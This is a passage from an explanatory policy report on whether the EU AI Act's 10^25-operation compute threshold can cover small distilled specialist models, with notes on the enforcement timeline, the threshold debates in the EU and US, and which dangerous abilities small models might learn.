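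The Act's introduction also suggests counting the computation used to generate synthetic data, but this adds little for distilled specialists. A teacher model that uses 100 billion parameters per token could generate 100 billion tokens of solutions with 2 × 10^22 operations, or 0.2% of the 10^25 threshold. Fenwick's *Technological Challenges for Regulatory Thresholds of AI Compute*, a law firm's analysis, notes that regulators can also classify a model by its measured abilities, so a capable distilled model below the threshold isn't automatically exempt.

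The EU AI Act's rules for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* timeline, and enforcement began on 2 August 2026. Three weeks later, the EU's AI Office sent developers its first formal requests for information, Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Amendments that took effect in July 2026 delayed other parts of the Act, but Steptoe's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter into Force* says they did not suspend the duties on general-purpose models.

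Much of the pressure to change the threshold comes from a concern that it will cover too many models, which is the opposite of Hooker's. The Commission can change the figure, but by April 2026 it had not committed to doing so, even though experts and EU governments had asked for an update (Bertuzzi, 2026, *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*). *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) forecast that 165 models would exceed 10^25 operations by the end of 2028. The United States is having a similar argument. EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* reports that in November 2026 Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, criticised a proposed threshold of 10^25 as about 100 times too low to single out the leading models.

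Raising the compute threshold would do nothing about small specialists, and lowering it enough to include them would cover a huge number of harmless models. How much this matters depends on which dangerous abilities a small model can learn. Finding and exploiting software flaws is like programming because a program can often check whether an attempt worked, so narrow training might make a small model much better at it. Abilities that need broad knowledge or long projects should be harder to fit into a small model. Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril* argues that new dangers will probably appear first in the models trained with the most computation. If so, a threshold that catches large models could give regulators some warning before developers distil the same abilities into small ones, but it would not stop those small models from spreading.
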